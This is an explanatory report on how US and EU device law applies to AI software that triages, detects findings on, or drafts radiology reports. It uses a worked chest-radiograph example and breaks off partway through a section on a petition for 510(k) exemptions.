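# Regulation of AI-Assisted Diagnostic Imaging Reports: Clinical Validation and Human Oversight

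## What is AI-assisted diagnostic reporting, and what does regulation try to control?

AI-assisted diagnostic reporting is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to help produce the written report on a medical image, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a mammogram. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, normally writes this report. Its two main parts are the findings (what the images show) and the impression (the radiologist's conclusion from them). The doctor who requested the examination relies on the report to decide on treatment and may never look at the images.

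AI products have supported parts of diagnostic reporting since at least 1998, the date of the oldest radiology product on the US government's list of authorised AI devices, ImageChecker, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). For most of that time, each product did a narrow task on one type of image, such as detecting suspicious spots on mammograms. Companies now sell software that writes an impression from findings a radiologist has dictated, and they are developing software that writes the whole report from the image. Regulators built much of their practice around the narrow products, and it is unclear whether the same rules can govern software that writes free text.

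### One radiograph, from acquisition to signature

In a hypothetical case, a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden pain in the left side of his chest. A doctor requests a chest radiograph (an ordinary chest X-ray), and a radiographer takes it. The image joins a worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist compares it with any earlier images and dictates her findings, which speech-recognition software transcribes. She adds an impression, checks the wording and signs the report, which makes it final.

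The image shows a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, where air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The pneumothorax probably explains the pain and can worsen within hours. The image also shows a nodule in the right lung, a round spot 9 millimetres across that causes no symptoms. Most nodules of this size are harmless, but some are early cancers, so the patient needs a follow-up CT scan.

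Software can enter this sequence at several points. "CAD" in the table stands for computer-aided.

| Kind of software | What it does with this radiograph |
|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | Moves the examination up the worklist because of a suspected pneumothorax |
| Detection (CADe) | Marks the suspected pneumothorax, the nodule or both on the image |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Estimates how likely the nodule is to be cancer |
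| Measurement | Gives the nodule's diameter |
| Impression generator | Writes an impression from the dictated findings, without analysing the image |
| Report drafter | Analyses the image and writes a draft report for the radiologist to check, change and sign |
| Autonomous reporting | Issues a report that no clinician has read |

The narrow products cover few of the findings a radiologist looks for. In *Narrow vs Generative AI*, a slide presentation to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee, Dreyer counted 220 possible findings on chest radiographs and found US diagnostic products for seven of them. Across all of radiology, he found products for 42 of 3,581 findings, or about 1%. He also noted that the FDA does not let triage products display their results on the image. In the example, the radiologist would learn that the case is urgent but would have to find the pneumothorax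 herself.

Detection products are starting to cover a broader range of findings. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared software that locates nodules, pneumothorax and other abnormalities on chest radiographs. Its developers derived it from a foundation model, a large general model on which companies build specific products. The software still does the traditional job of detection, so the use of a foundation model does not determine what kind of output the radiologist receives.

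In practice, a single product can also combine several of these categories. Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026) describes a system that combines speech recognition, measurements, AI-generated findings and AI-generated impressions. A radiologist using it might see a single screen of text produced by several of these functions.

A report drafter produces text before the radiologist interprets the image, reversing the order of the dictated workflow. She then judges the text against the image, which raises the problem of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it). The appeal of drafters is speed. Dreyer put the gain in diagnostic efficiency from an accurate drafter at about 150%, though his slides don't include a derivation.

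Several companies are seeking US authorisation for drafters. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers First Read, Aidoc's drafter for chest radiographs. A company press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), announced the same designation for another drafter in November. The designation gives a product priority in FDA review but does not permit the company to sell it.

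Autonomous reporting has gone further in Europe, at least for normal examinations. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reported that the breast-screening company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist. A chest product with that kind of permission should pass the example radiograph to a human because the image is not normal, but it will do so only if the software recognises the abnormality.

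### How a model turns an image into text

A report drafter typically uses a vision-language model, which joins a network that processes images to one that produces text. The image network divides the radiograph into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers representing its visual pattern. A connecting layer converts those lists into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. The language model then calculates, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next:

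P(next word | image, words already written)

The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the report is complete. (Strictly, the units are often fragments of words.)

The model learns these probabilities from large numbers of images paired with radiologists' reports. During training, developers adjust its internal numbers until it assigns higher probabilities to the words the radiologists used. The probabilities therefore reflect the habits of report writing as well as the image. Most chest reports contain some version of "no pneumothorax", so that phrase starts with a high probability, which a faint line at the edge of the lung, a possible sign of pneumothorax, has to outweigh.

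The software can write different reports for the same scan because it may choose each word at random from the probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a scan shows a nodule in the right lung. After "The right lung", the model gives a 60% probability to "is", which leads to "is clear", and 40% to "contains", which leads to "contains a nodule". About four runs in ten will then mention the nodule. Because each word affects the ones after it, an early difference can alter the rest of the report. A developer can instead make the software always choose the most probable word, but in this example every report would then omit the nodule. Reports can still vary under that setting, for instance when the supplier updates the model.

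The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for the agency's advisers, describes non-generative models as generally reproducible but notes that generative products may give different outputs for the same input. The agency therefore included repeated runs among the tests it proposed in an August 2026 discussion paper, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

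One advantage of a drafter over a chatbot is that the drafter's manufacturer can fix the instructions, so only the examination changes from patient to patient. Dreyer listed fixed instructions among his conditions for low-risk use, along with a visible image, an expert user and monitoring. Fixed instructions narrow the model's input, but the model can still write a very wide range of sentences.

### Omissions and fabricated findings

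A correct set of findings for the example might be: "Small left apical pneumothorax. 9 mm nodule in the right lung. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal." (Apical means at the top of the lung, and a pleural effusion is fluid around it.)

Now suppose that the software drafts: "Small left apical pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. The right lung is clear. Heart size normal."

The draft omits the nodule and reports an effusion that isn't there. The FDA and others call fabricated content like this effusion a hallucination. The text is fluent and describes the pneumothorax correctly, and that correct description may make the rest of the draft more believable.

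The invented effusion is easier for the radiologist to catch than the missed nodule. She can check for the effusion by looking at the base of the left lung, where she will see no fluid. The nodule is missing from the draft, which reads only "right lung is clear", so she can find it only by searching that lung as carefully as she would have without the software. An invented effusion may lead to an unnecessary scan, while a missed nodule may delay a cancer diagnosis by months or years.

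Software that only looks for pneumothorax would also have left the nodule unmarked, but nobody should take that to mean the rest of the chest is normal. Doctors do expect a report to cover the whole examination, so they assume that anything it doesn't mention is normal.

### What the regulatory terms mean

Medical device law covers software as well as physical equipment. In the US, FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* sets out the statutory definition, which includes products intended for use in the diagnosis of disease. Exactly which reporting software falls under the definition is a separate legal question, but the definition depends heavily on intended use, meaning the purpose the manufacturer states or implies for the product. The FDA can infer that purpose from the manufacturer's statements, the product's design and how the manufacturer distributes it.

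Intended use also determines what counts as a failure. If a manufacturer sells triage software only for pneumothorax, a missed nodule falls outside its intended use. The boundary is harder to draw for software that drafts reports. The FDA's 2024 paper gives the example of software meant to summarise a conversation between a patient and a clinician, which could hallucinate a diagnosis that neither of them raised. Software that writes a report's impression could likewise go from summarising to diagnosing by adding a disease the radiologist never dictated.

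Regulators set stricter requirements for riskier products. In the US, FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* describes three classes, from Class I for the lowest risk to Class III for the highest. Premarket controls are requirements a manufacturer must meet before selling a product, such as submitting test results. Postmarket controls apply once the product is on sale and include reporting serious incidents and correcting faults.

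A large part of premarket work consists of two separate checks, verification and clinical validation. Verification checks whether the manufacturer built the software to its specification. If the specification requires a draft within 60 seconds, with a side (left or right) for every lung finding, engineers can test both. Software that passes these tests could still miss most nodules. Clinical validation tests whether the software works for its intended purpose in the intended patients. Software that drafts reports well from radiographs of upright patients may do worse with patients lying down, because the air of a pneumothorax collects in a different place. If the intended use includes emergency departments, the validation has to include patients lying down.

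This testing mainly uses two measures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency radiographs show a pneumothorax according to the reference standard (the answer that testers treat as true, such as a panel's reading). If the software flags 45 of the 50, its sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%. If it leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, its specificity is 855/950, also 90%. But it has also raised 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its 140 flags are right. Both figures measure performance on a single yes-or-no question, while a draft report covers many such questions and also gives sides, sizes and degrees of certainty.

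### How many products the US has authorised

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices contained 1,614 entries in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The list covers decisions through 29 June, and the FDA has cautioned that it is not exhaustive. The radiology figure also includes products that do not interpret images for a doctor. When the imaging total was about 900, Dreyer classed only 13% as diagnostic and the rest as triage or non-diagnostic tools.

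Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. This is a weaker claim than showing that patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the published literature for evidence on devices cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

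As of September 2026, Mesko had found no authorised device that uses generative AI, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive the same after the August discussion paper. Innolitics, a consultancy, cites an exception, UpDoc, a patient follow-up tool cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for medical decisions. The disagreement is about definitions, and UpDoc does not write imaging reports.

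### Who controls what

Device regulators control what a manufacturer may claim for its product, what evidence it must have and what it must do when the product fails, but not how doctors practise. In the US, state medical boards license physicians and can discipline them. In the EU, radiation-protection law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure, including evaluating the result. Hospitals choose the software, connect it to particular scanners, decide who sees its output and train the staff.

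The risk posed by diagnostic reporting software depends partly on where its output goes. The American College of Radiology (2025), the main US professional body for radiologists, told the FDA that software that drafts reports is less risky when a radiologist reviews the original image and can correct all of the text. It called the risk "exponentially higher" if the draft goes straight to the patient and the referring doctor, since most of them could not recognise an error.

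Suppose the example draft reaches the patient's record with the nodule still missing. The manufacturer may have tested too few small nodules, the radiologist may have signed without searching the right lung, or the hospital may have connected the software to a type of examination outside its intended use. All three failures can affect the same report, and a different body would have to act on each. Responsibility is least settled for software that worked at first and then got worse. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she expects vendors to keep their products working well, but that in her experience they don't always do so.

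## When is report-writing software a medical device?

Device law places duties on a manufacturer only if its product is legally a medical device, and much reporting software is a borderline case. Whether it qualifies depends heavily on the software's input in the US, and on what the manufacturer intends the software to do in the EU. The two approaches give the same result for report drafters but probably different results for impression generators.

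### The four US criteria

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the US definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health care professional decide about a patient's care. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
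2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may take a different approach if that approach satisfies the statute.

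Report drafters do not meet the first criterion, because the FDA applies it to the input, and software that takes a medical image and has a medical purpose remains a device. Processing and analysis include enhancing the image, measuring something on it, separating normal from abnormal structures, and working out the size or location of a suspected nodule. A drafter has to do several of these things to write its text. It would still be a device if its output took a different form. A ranked list of possible diagnoses is normally acceptable under the third criterion, but the FDA still treats the software as a device if it derives the list from how an abnormality looks on an image.

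Under the second criterion, the FDA accepts the kind of information that clinicians exchange when they discuss a patient, including radiology reports. A radiologist's written description of a nodule is therefore medical information, although the nodule's appearance on the radiograph is image data. The agency also accepts a summary of findings from legally marketed detection software, such as the number of marks placed on the image. This suggests that a text program could use the output of a separate, authorised image product without failing the first criterion.

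The third criterion covers software that informs a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Software that lists diagnostic or treatment options meets this criterion, but software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" or addresses recommendations to patients does not.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that manufacturers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also alert the user to missing or unexpected data. Software for time-critical decisions fails this criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency's concern is automation bias, which includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

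### The radiology example

One example in the 2026 guidance is, in effect, an impression generator. The software analyses a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health care professional should then review, revise and finalise the text. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes the full wording, which also covers pathology reports.

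Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example dictates her findings on the chest radiograph, including the small pneumothorax and the 9-millimetre nodule, and the software writes: "Small left pneumothorax. Right lung nodule, CT recommended." The software meets the first criterion because it received only her words, and the second because those words are medical information. It fails the third because it recommends one specific test. It therefore remains a device, but under its enforcement discretion policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

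The law firm Covington notes that, for the example to apply, the software must not analyse the underlying image and must base any diagnostic recommendation only on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. If the manufacturer adds image analysis, the software fails the first criterion and the FDA actively regulates it, even if the radiologist sees the same impression on her screen.

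The condition that only one option is appropriate is hard to apply. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the agency still expects software to list the appropriate options but accepts that some lists have one item. If guidelines supported either a CT scan or a repeat radiograph for a patient, software that offered only the CT would fall outside the FDA's enforcement discretion. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The manufacturer of a product with a narrow purpose might decide this once, before sale, but an impression generator writes about whatever the radiologist dictates, so the answer can change from one patient to the next.

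Time pressure is another difficulty, because the man in the example is an emergency patient. The FDA has not said exactly which decisions are time-critical. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the agency accepts some software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but would require premarket review if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. By that standard, an impression generator may not qualify for enforcement discretion when used on emergency radiographs, but might when used on routine outpatient examinations.

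It is also unclear how a language model meets the fourth criterion. A manufacturer can describe the training data and report test results, but the radiologist still won't know why the model left a particular finding out of an impression. The guidance lists AI techniques among the methods manufacturers might summarise, but it does not explain how an AI product could meet the criterion. Developers could argue that the radiologist needs no further explanation because she dictated the findings herself. This seems reasonable for the summary but less convincing for the recommendation, where she would need to know which guideline the software applied.

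### "Not a device" and "not enforced"

Software that meets all four criteria falls outside the device definition altogether, which gives it a different legal status from software under enforcement discretion. One of the FDA's examples is a program that takes a patient's age, sex and radiologist's report, which describes low bone density and tiny fractures in the neck, and lists follow-up options. It can qualify because it offers a list, provided that the doctor can review the basis for it. Congress allowed the US health secretary to return a type of software to device regulation if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary does this by issuing an order after notice and public comment.

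The impression generator in the radiology example is still a device, so the FDA could withdraw its policy without such an order. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the agency chose this route instead of widening its reading of the third criterion, since the outcome for developers is the same. The difference matters more to a company planning several years ahead, because later FDA leadership could reverse the policy the company relies on. For a hospital, neither status means that the FDA has examined the software's accuracy.

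The discretion is new. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School told Carey that under the previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA would have regulated the software in the radiology example because it gives a specific diagnostic recommendation, even though it works only from text. Lotter said the change "opens the door" to many uses of language models, but he expected little effect on traditional products that analyse images.

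The FDA changed its legal interpretation less than this might suggest. In both versions, a specific output fails the third criterion. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the agency deleted passages that treated any single output, or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, as a reason for regulation. It also moved most of its discussion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect. The 29 January correction removed leftover references to time-critical decisions.

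The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington did not see a fundamental deregulatory shift. Covington is clearly right about image analysis, but the change is substantial for impression generators, because a manufacturer that meets the conditions can now sell its product without first showing the FDA any evidence.

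### The EU test

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose in humans, such as the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. The manufacturer's label, instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation establish that purpose.

More detailed advice comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the member states. Its current document on software, number 2019-11, is MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The group sets out five steps:

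1. Check that the product is software, meaning instructions that process input data and create output data.
2. Check whether it is an accessory to a medical device or controls one. If so, it comes under device law by that route.
3. Ask whether it does more with data than store, archive, communicate, compress without loss or perform a simple search.
4. Ask whether it does this for the benefit of individual patients.
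5. Ask whether it has a medical purpose of its own.

A report drafter clearly passes the last three steps. An impression generator probably does too, because it creates new text about one patient, and an impression is meant to state what the findings mean for diagnosis. MDCG says that software which processes, interprets, creates or modifies medical information may be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. It also treats decision-support software as a device when the software combines general medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment.

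The group gives no example of an impression generator, so a manufacturer could argue that its product only tidies the radiologist's wording. Word processing is not a medical purpose, and cosmetic changes to how data looks do not readily make software a device. But this argument weakens once the software chooses which findings are important enough for the impression, and is very hard to maintain if it adds a recommendation.

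The EU test does not have the US exclusion for advice that a professional can review. A radiologist's signature may affect how risky the software is, but it does not exempt the software from device law. The impression generator in the FDA's example could therefore be sold in the US without premarket review, but in the EU it would probably have to meet the requirements for its risk class.

### Six hard cases

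The table applies both tests to six kinds of software. Neither authority has published an example for every case, so several entries are inferences from the criteria.

| Software | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation that only transcribes speech | Probably not a device | Normally not a device |
| Impression generator that adds one guideline-based recommendation | Device, but under enforcement discretion if it meets the conditions | Probably a device |
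| Proofreader that uses only the text | Probably not a device if it makes clerical checks; clinical advice has to meet the four criteria | Probably not a device if it makes clerical checks; probably a device if it gives clinical advice |
| Proofreader that also analyses the image | Device | Device |
| Plain-language summary sent to a patient | Device if it gives recommendations; unclear if it only rewords | Probably a device if it adds medical information; unclear if it only rewords |
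| General chatbot given a scan | Device if the vendor intends it to interpret scans; otherwise unclear | Device if the vendor intends it to interpret scans; otherwise probably not |

MDCG lists speech-to-text among general communication systems, which normally fall outside the definition of a medical device, although dictation errors can do serious harm. For example, dropping "no" from "no pneumothorax" reverses the finding. In the US, the statute excludes several kinds of software besides decision support, and the FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) covers these. According to Covington, the FDA has previously indicated that some software that facilitates clinical documentation counts as administrative support and does not need to meet the four criteria. The firm adds that it is unclear which documentation tools this includes.

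Text-only proofreading software might flag a report that places a pneumothorax on the left in the findings and on the right in the impression. That is close to a clerical check. If the software also suggests a follow-up CT because the report mentions a nodule, it is giving advice about a patient. It would then be in much the same position as the impression generator in the US, and would look like decision support in the EU.

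If the proofreading software instead compares the report with the image and warns the radiologist that she has not mentioned a nodule, it performs the same function as detection software, and both regulatory systems treat it as a device. This is true even if the radiologist has already written her report and the software only offers a second check.

Plain-language summaries are hard to classify because they are written for patients rather than professionals. The US exclusion covers software that supports professionals, and the FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device. Rewording "9 mm nodule" as "a small spot in your lung" may not be a recommendation. Adding "this is probably harmless" gives the patient an assessment that the radiologist did not make, and "you don't need another scan" is advice. A company has a better case for the exclusion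 if the summary goes to a clinician first, since the FDA accepts software that helps professionals assemble discharge papers. In the EU, software for either patients or doctors can be a device, so the outcome depends on whether the rewording has a medical purpose.

With a general chatbot, the uncertainty is mainly about intended use. OpenAI has announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT where patients can share medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*. If a vendor offers to interpret a patient's scan, its software fails the first and third US criteria. This is true even if the patient uploads a phone photograph of the scan, because the FDA counts any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also concludes that online services offering image interpretation directly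 to consumers generally come under the FDA's authority.

A vendor may say that it sells a general assistant and does not intend it for diagnosis. The four criteria do not resolve this, since they matter only for software that would otherwise be a device. Hardian Health raises a similar problem with OpenEvidence, a broad medical question-answering product. Users can type in almost anything, including a question about a specific patient, and may receive a single diagnosis. A disclaimer may not be enough in the US, where the FDA considers more than the vendor's statements. The EU definition relies more on the manufacturer's own materials, so a chatbot whose vendor makes no medical claims could stay outside EU device law even if many patients give it scans.

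When one product combines several of these functions, the FDA applies the criteria to each, so transcription does not become a device just because the same package contains image analysis. MDCG also allows manufacturers to separate medical modules from non-medical ones, but they must clearly identify the boundary. If a medical module relies on the screen of a non-medical platform, the manufacturer must include that screen in the module's evaluation. This could apply to a reporting system that shows dictated text and AI findings together.

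### Should the input decide?

A common-sense objection to the US line is that it depends on the software's input instead of the risk to the patient. Suppose the radiologist dictates both the nodule and the pneumothorax, but the impression generator writes only "Right lung nodule, CT recommended." An emergency doctor who reads only the impression may send the man home with an untreated pneumothorax. A report drafter that missed the pneumothorax could cause the same harm, yet the FDA would enforce device requirements against the drafter and possibly not against the impression generator. The FDA also actively regulates software that only measures the nodule's diameter as a device, although measurement errors will often matter less.

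The line can also discourage manufacturers from adding a useful safety feature. An impression generator has to analyse the image to warn about abnormalities that the radiologist overlooked, and this new function needs FDA authorisation.

The FDA's 2019 draft guidance was closer to a risk test. It used an international framework that distinguished software that "drives" clinical management from software that "informs" it. The agency abandoned this framework in 2022 and adopted stricter conditions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). But Congress set the first criterion, so the FDA could not remove it through guidance under either approach.

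The best defence of drawing the line at whether software takes an image is that the type of input is a good guide to how easily the user can catch an error. A radiologist can check an impression against the few sentences she has just dictated. If the impression omits a pneumothorax she mentioned, the evidence is on the same screen and will normally remain in the findings section of the signed report. But if software drafts a statement from the image that the lungs are clear, she has to interpret the radiograph again to check it. The line is also easy to apply before sale, since a manufacturer knows whether its software takes an image but may not know how much harm its errors will cause.

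Text-only software can still be a medical device. The FDA treats software as a device if it uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre, because the decision is specific and time-critical. Another example is software that lists follow-up options based on a patient's record, including her latest mammography report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it is still a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it considered, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables influenced its advice. The third and fourth criteria therefore cover some of the risk that the first does not.

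The EU avoids part of the objection by using purpose to decide whether software is a device, and then considering risk when deciding how strictly to regulate it. The MDCG states explicitly that the risk of harm is not a criterion for the first decision. An impression generator would probably be regulated as a device and face requirements that reflect the harm a wrong impression could do. The drawback is that more low-risk software is also regulated. The FDA is now considering a risk framework for generative AI, on which it invited comments until 19 October 2026, but the proposal concerns medical devices and would not by itself bring excluded text software under regulation.

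The defence of the US line is persuasive when the radiologist compares each impression with her findings, but weaker when she signs without doing so. Lotter listed wrong recommendations that the professional fails to catch among the risks of such software. The FDA may also have trouble finding out how often this happens, because the duty to report serious incidents is one of the device requirements it does not intend to enforce against qualifying impression generators. It could therefore have little evidence for deciding whether to keep or withdraw the policy.

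## How does the US authorise software that reads images?

Report drafters are medical devices in the US, so their manufacturers normally need the FDA's permission to sell them. Imaging AI usually gets this through 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that a product is similar to one already legally on the market, but a drafter that reports on a whole chest radiograph has no close match.

### Three routes to market

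The route depends on the product's risk class and on whether a similar product already exists. US law divides devices into three classes (FDA notice, Federal Register, 2025). Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the FDA. Class II devices also need special controls, and the FDA must know enough about that type of device to write them. A device belongs in Class III if the FDA does not know enough to write adequate special controls and the device supports life, is important in preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk.

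Premarket approval, the most demanding of the three routes, is for Class III devices. The manufacturer has to show reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective without relying on a comparison with another device. ImageChecker, the mammography software from 1998, went through premarket approval. In 2020 the FDA moved that kind of detection software to Class II, and imaging AI now rarely goes through premarket approval.

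For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer picks a predicate, meaning a legally sold device that does not need premarket approval, and argues that its own product is substantially equivalent. The argument runs as follows:

1. The new product has the same intended use as the predicate.
2. It has the same technological characteristics, or the manufacturer identifies the differences.
3. The differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
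4. Where there are differences, data show that the new product is at least as safe and effective.

Suppose a company chooses a cleared pneumothorax detector as the predicate for its own software, which marks pneumothorax on chest radiographs. Both products direct a radiologist's attention to a possible pneumothorax, so they have the same intended use. The new software uses a different neural network, but the FDA's main question is still how often it misses a pneumothorax or marks one that isn't there. The company answers with test results. Once the FDA clears the software, another company can use it as a predicate.

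De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The law puts a device with no predicate in Class III by default, but a company can use a De Novo request to ask the FDA to place it in Class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, it defines a new device type, with special controls for Class II types, and later products of that type can use the 510(k) route. The FDA created the triage type this way in 2018, when it authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, which alerts doctors to suspected strokes on CT scans. It authorised Clairity's Allix5 through De Novo in May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

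### The device types for imaging software

Five sections of the federal device regulations, 21 CFR 892.2050 to 892.2090, cover most software that handles radiology images, but none covers everything that report-drafting software does.

| Device type | What it does | What a report drafter adds |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2050, image management and processing | Displays, enhances or measures images for a clinician to interpret | Interprets the image itself |
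| 892.2060, diagnosis (CADx) | Characterises lesions that may be cancer | Covers conditions that have nothing to do with cancer, such as pneumothorax |
| 892.2070, detection (CADe) | Directs attention to areas that may be abnormal, without recommending a diagnosis | Suggests a diagnosis in the impression |
| 892.2080, triage (CADt) | Alerts clinicians to urgent examinations, without marking a location | States where the abnormality is |
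| 892.2090, combined detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Detects, locates and characterises specific findings | Describes normal anatomy, compares earlier images and may recommend a next step |

The combined type comes closest. The correct findings for the emergency patient are "Small left apical pneumothorax. 9 mm nodule in the right lung. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal." Combined-type software could plausibly supply the content of the first two sentences. The last two fit the type less easily because they say that something is absent or normal.

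The number of possible findings is also a problem, because the special controls for these types require performance testing, which manufacturers have usually done one finding at a time. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafter company Cognita, said of the possible findings in a draft report, "We can't do every one" (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

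A manufacturer could still try the 510(k) route, using a combined detection and diagnosis product as the predicate. It would have to persuade the FDA that drafting a report on the whole image is the same intended use as detecting and characterising a few named findings. That looks difficult, so De Novo seems the more natural route for software that drafts such broad reports. The special controls written for the first product authorised that way would also apply to its competitors' products.

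### Foundation models with narrow outputs

These obstacles come from what the manufacturer claims the software does. A product built on a very general model can still fit an existing device type if its output is narrow enough.

DeepHealth did this with its chest X-ray detector, which the FDA cleared as a CADe device in September 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the detector locates four categories of abnormality: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the central chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs, such as pneumothorax. For the emergency patient, it might mark both the pneumothorax and the nodule, and the radiologist would write the entire report.

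Aidoc (2026) reports that its cleared triage software for abdominal CT shares an architecture with First Read, its unauthorised software for drafting chest reports. The company presents this as carrying a clinically validated foundation into report drafting. The engineering argument is reasonable, but it provides little evidence that the drafts are accurate, because correctly flagging a scan as urgent does not test whether the same architecture can describe a chest in words.

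Companies have also started to cover more conditions with a single product. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* describes a cleared product that covers seven acute abdominal conditions, five of them new to AI triage in the US. This is progress for triage, but a manufacturer adding seven conditions at a time would need a long time to cover everything in a full report.

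### The Harrison.ai petition

On 22 October 2025, Harrison.ai, an imaging AI company that sells broader products abroad than in the US, asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The request covered products for computer-aided detection (CADe), computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), both combined, and triage, which the company said made up about 15% of clearances on the FDA's AI list.

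Harrison.ai argued that the US process delays useful software. According to the petition, as reported by Carey in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, manufacturers often cut their products down for the American market and seek clearance only for narrowly defined tasks. Harrison.ai's own nine clearances cover 13 chest X-ray and brain CT indications, according to its blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. At that rate, a company would need about 150 clearances to cover the 220 chest findings that Dreyer listed, though newer products that cover several conditions show that the rate can improve. Harrison.ai added that the delay hurts rural patients most, because a chest X-ray taken at night may wait much longer for a radiologist.

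Under the proposal, a manufacturer could skip the 510(k) for a new product on these conditions:

- It already held a relevant clearance. A triage clearance would exempt only later triage products, but a CADe, CADx or combined clearance would exempt later products of all three kinds.
- It ran a post-market plan that included performance monitoring.
- It let users export the software's results and read the instructions within the software.
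- It supplied only sites that trained their staff on the device, and the main users were qualified to interpret the images without it.
- It continued to meet the existing special controls and the rules on quality systems, registration and listing.

Exempt products would have stayed in Class II, with the usual audits, incident reports and recalls, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. Manufacturers could still have used the ordinary 510(k) route. The petition cited partial exemptions that the FDA granted in 2018 as a precedent.

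The exemption was not written for software that drafts reports, and it probably would not have covered a broad drafting tool. Under the general limits on exemptions, a manufacturer must still submit a 510(k) if its device has a different intended use or works by a fundamentally different technology. But the manufacturer would have first decided for itself whether its product exceeded those limits, without FDA review.

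### What the radiologists' societies objected to

The FDA published the petition on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February. The procedure was unusually fast. If the agency had not responded within 180 days of receiving the petition, the law would have treated the exemption as granted.

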